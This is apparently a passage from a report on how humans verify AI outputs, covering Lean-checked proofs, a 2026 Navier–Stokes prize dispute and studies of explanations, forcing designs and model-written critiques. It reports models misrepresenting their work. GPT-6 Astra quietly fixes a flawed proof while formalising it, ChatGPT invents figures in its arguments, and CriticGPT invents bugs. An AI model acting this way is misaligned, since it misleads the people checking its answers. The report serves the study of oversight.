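A proof written in Lean avoids most disputes about missing steps. A small, trusted program checks the whole proof, so a phrase such as "by standard arguments" cannot replace a step. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement is a theorem.

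But the program can't tell whether the formal statement matches the question. Someone could state Problem 728 in Lean without the extra conditions, set b = n, and get a valid proof that doesn't answer the intended question. A human judge still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with what the question meant. This is usually much easier than checking the proof, but it requires the same knowledge as finding the error in Problem 75.

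The formal proof may also differ from the written one that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it produced a correct proof with the right factors. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the Lean proof might wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

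#### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A disagreement in autumn 2026 was about both what a question meant and whether two versions of a proof matched. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow under these equations always stays smooth or can "blow up" in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up is possible, with a Lean version of about 230,000 lines. Its proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid.

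The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them wins the prize. Under A and B, flows without an outside force always stay smooth. Under C and D, a flow can break down, and an outside force is allowed. De Domenico (2026) reports in *No, AI hasn’t officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet* that OpenAI says its result "resolves" the prize problem by establishing C and D.

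Critics object that this follows the wording of the problem but misses its point. Showing that a carefully chosen force can make a fluid blow up is different from showing that a fluid can do so by itself. Liu says that OpenAI's result does not solve the unforced Millennium Problem. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, says the proof appears eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole".

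OpenAI has a better case than Aletheia had on Problem 75, because the official prize description explicitly permits a force, whereas Erdős left out a condition by mistake. A judge could reasonably award the prize based on the wording and still say that the more interesting question was open in September.

Bastounis and colleagues raised a different objection, that OpenAI's written proof doesn't match its Lean version. In one step, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. In another, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, although Liu presents their paper as a challenge to the formal statement. They also don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean check doesn't verify it, so it still needs ordinary refereeing.

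The Week's *Proof* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge say OpenAI's proof copied their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that blow-up can happen without an outside force. It comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but Liu notes that they had not yet released the numerical part, so outsiders couldn't check all of it. Whether the unforced question is also settled depends on that part.

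Also on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note. No person could referee it line by line, so human reviewers judge little besides whether the formal statement expresses the hypothesis correctly. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the hypothesis means. Many of the problems on Bloom's website are just as short, but far fewer people have checked what they mean.

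## Experiments on helping judges catch wrong answers

Most people who judge a model's answer lack the knowledge or time that referees use to catch subtle errors in a proof. Researchers have tried simpler ways to help them, such as extra evidence, a pause before the answer appears, or criticism from another model. Nearly all these trials used sound questions with wrong answers, so they provide little direct evidence about faulty questions.

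### Evidence and opposing arguments

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true or false. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection that people had written to fool readers. One group of 16 saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third saw a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), a fourth saw both, and a fifth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, known as contrastive explanations.

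People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, and these averages don't show how people did when the verdicts were wrong.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Discrimination |
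|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |

Discrimination is again Youden's J. It counts a verdict that matches ChatGPT's as acceptance, even in the groups that never saw ChatGPT's verdict.

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. Contrastive explanations, which argue both for and against a claim, removed this harm, but people then did worse when ChatGPT was right, because they had to choose between two arguments that could both sound convincing. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT's supporting argument gave his rank as third and its opposing argument gave it as fifth, so a reader who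 doesn't know the answer can't tell which figure ChatGPT made up.

Contrastive explanations did not help people judge more accurately than the passages did. Accuracy was six points lower when ChatGPT was right and two points higher when it was wrong, but neither difference was reliable. Adding the explanation to the passages didn't reliably improve accuracy either, and people took slightly longer.

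At the rates in the table, contrastive explanations give better overall accuracy than ordinary ones only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. Models often fail on faulty problems, but contrastive explanations may not help there. If a problem lacks a number, the arguments for two different answers could both rely on an invented one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which debates helped people judge answers about stories they couldn't read in full. On faulty problems, though, debates between models could have the same weakness as contrastive explanations, because a debater assigned to defend one answer has little reason to point out that the question has no answer.

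For about a fifth of the claims, the ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed to judge them, and people who relied on the passages did much worse on those claims. They had to answer "true" or "false", so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have recognised that they couldn't tell.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach is to make people think before they see the model's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of cases.

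Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Three others, called cognitive forcing functions, delayed the suggestion. In one, people made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. Each participant tried two designs.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With a forcing design, people followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to bad suggestions.

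Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy (57% compared with 56%), so it must have lowered accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. The averages imply that people then picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Discrimination rose from roughly 8 points to 19, so forcing apparently did more than make people suspicious of the AI.

These results don't show that deciding first works by itself, because Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs and found no significant differences between them. They also emphasise that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, but on average the ratings were only modestly worse. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale. The differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were small enough to be due to chance.

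Forcing may not work as well for other decisions. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

### Clearer displays of reasoning

*AI Watchdog* also describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. Displaying the reasoning better might make checking easier.

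In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 125 students and schoolbook mathematics problems. One group read solutions as plain text. The others used interactive displays that presented the same steps as highlighted text, lines of simple code or a graph. All three displays also put the problem next to the solution, with a colour-coded summary of the quantities.

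| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained a planted error, so a student who rejected all ten would have scored 90%, better than any group did. The gain in correct verdicts could therefore come entirely from students being more suspicious.

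The share of faulty steps located is better evidence. The solutions had four to seven steps, so someone guessing would find the faulty one at most a quarter of the time. The displays probably helped students find errors, but each student saw only one sound solution, which is too few to show whether false alarms also rose. The paper also gives exactly the same test result for verdicts, located steps and time. At least two of these are probably copying errors, so the statistics need checking.

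A trial with equal numbers of right and wrong answers was less encouraging. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had 80 people each judge four solutions by Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model. Two were right, and two contained the model's own mistakes. One group saw ordinary step-by-step text, and the other saw self-contained steps labelled as goals, premises and results, with links between them.

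People rated the structured version as easier to use and more useful, but they judged 62% of solutions correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary text. Half of the solutions were right, so these figures correspond to discrimination of 24 and 36 points. Of the 37 people with structured steps, 13 recognised at least one mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. These differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the structure helped. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefit, since the structured solutions were about three times as long.

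#### Tools for long reasoning traces

Both experiments used short solutions. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool for reasoning traces with dozens of steps or more. It maps which steps depend on which, checks factual claims against web sources and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. In a test on 13 traces, it flagged 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct.

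Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study had no comparison group, so these ratings don't show that the tool improved their judgment. In one case, a user followed a baseball statistic through a trace by DeepSeek-R1. The model first wrote that it wasn't sure of the figure, but later used it as fact without any new evidence.

This kind of tool could expose some faulty problems, because its logic check also flags steps that rely on an unstated assumption. An invented number doesn't follow from anything in the problem, so the check should flag the step that introduces it. The user would still have to distinguish that flag from the false alarms.

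The problem summary in the displays by Zhou and colleagues might also help judges notice missing information. One of their problems asks for the area of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. If the problem left out the tile size, a summary of the given facts would contain two counts and no length. But a model writes the summary, and it could add a plausible tile size that the problem didn't give.

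For an ambiguous request, it may be more useful to let people change the model's assumptions. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a prototype that displays the model's reasoning as an editable tree of topics. In a study with 16 people, users could quickly interrupt mistaken reasoning and steer the model towards what they wanted.

### Critiques written by models

A second model can also look for flaws and describe them to the judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid raters to list the flaws in summaries that answered questions about a long text. Some raters also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. These raters found about 50% more flaws than those without critiques, and took only slightly longer.

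Raters might have accepted bad critiques. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw, and then judge whether other raters had found it. Raters found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summary writers considered a similar share of critiques valid in both groups, 71% with help and 73% without. But assisted raters wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

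The critiques helped people find real errors in the summaries with planted flaws. Because all of these summaries were flawed, the test couldn't measure how often critiques lead people to reject a sound answer. On ordinary summaries by a model, critiques lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, which could reflect better detection, greater suspicion or both.

Most of the model's critiques were about omissions from a summary, which is encouraging because people are bad at noticing omissions. The model's training data also included questions on topics the text didn't cover, for which the right answer was blank. A critic trained this way might learn to flag made-up information in an answer.

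#### Invented bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to review programs. The human reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Their reviews covered the serious problems more completely when they started from CriticGPT's comments.

CriticGPT alone was about as thorough as reviewers using it, but it invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Reviewers working without it did both the least. Reviewers who used CriticGPT therefore filtered out some of its false critiques, but not all.

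McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it claimed to find a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated only 6% as similarly poor. The comparison favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. In the other 76%, the reviewer found no problem that serious, so a judge who trusted every critique would reject many good answers.

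CriticGPT attaches each comment to a passage it quotes from the answer. It can therefore flag an invented number, but it has nothing to quote when a condition is missing from both the question and the answer. A critic for faulty problems would also need to comment on the question.

A critique may lead someone to reject an answer for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies of such methods score only whether the judge accepts or rejects the answer, not whether the judge found the real flaw. Someone who rejects "Paco has seven pencils" because they suspect an arithmetic slip may accept "Paco has eight pencils" from the next model.

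### Checking the question first

No published trial seems to have required judges to check a possibly faulty question, by listing its interpretations or trying to solve it, before judging a model's answer. One may exist in another field, such as education research. The decide-first design in the meal experiment is similar, but every meal had a right answer.

An experiment on writing tasks comes closer to checking for hidden assumptions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people an AI's plan for a piece of writing, such as an analysis of product reviews. Before reviewing the AI's draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions. A second considered how changing a key step would affect the result, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

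Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort, but participants thought questions about changing a step were more helpful. Asking both kinds of question wasn't clearly better and may have been worse. Overreliance may have fallen partly because participants became more suspicious. Finding an assumption in a written plan is also easier than finding one that a model never states.

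Solving the problem first should help most when a necessary number is missing. A judge who tries to work out how far James runs without knowing the length of a sprint will get stuck before seeing a model's plausible distance. Solving first should help less with ambiguous and trick problems, because the judge may make the same mistake as the model. Many people got the car wash and Moses questions wrong when they answered for themselves.

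Listing interpretations could help judges with ambiguity, but only if they can think of more than one. For the two-children puzzle, a specific prompt such as "How did we learn that one child is a boy?" would probably work better than a general request to look for ambiguity. A second model could suggest such prompts.

The grading guide by Sun and colleagues includes an unsolvable question, which suggests that examples may be an easier way to prepare judges. But telling people to look for a fault could make them see faults in sound questions, as happened with the automated grader of moral arguments.
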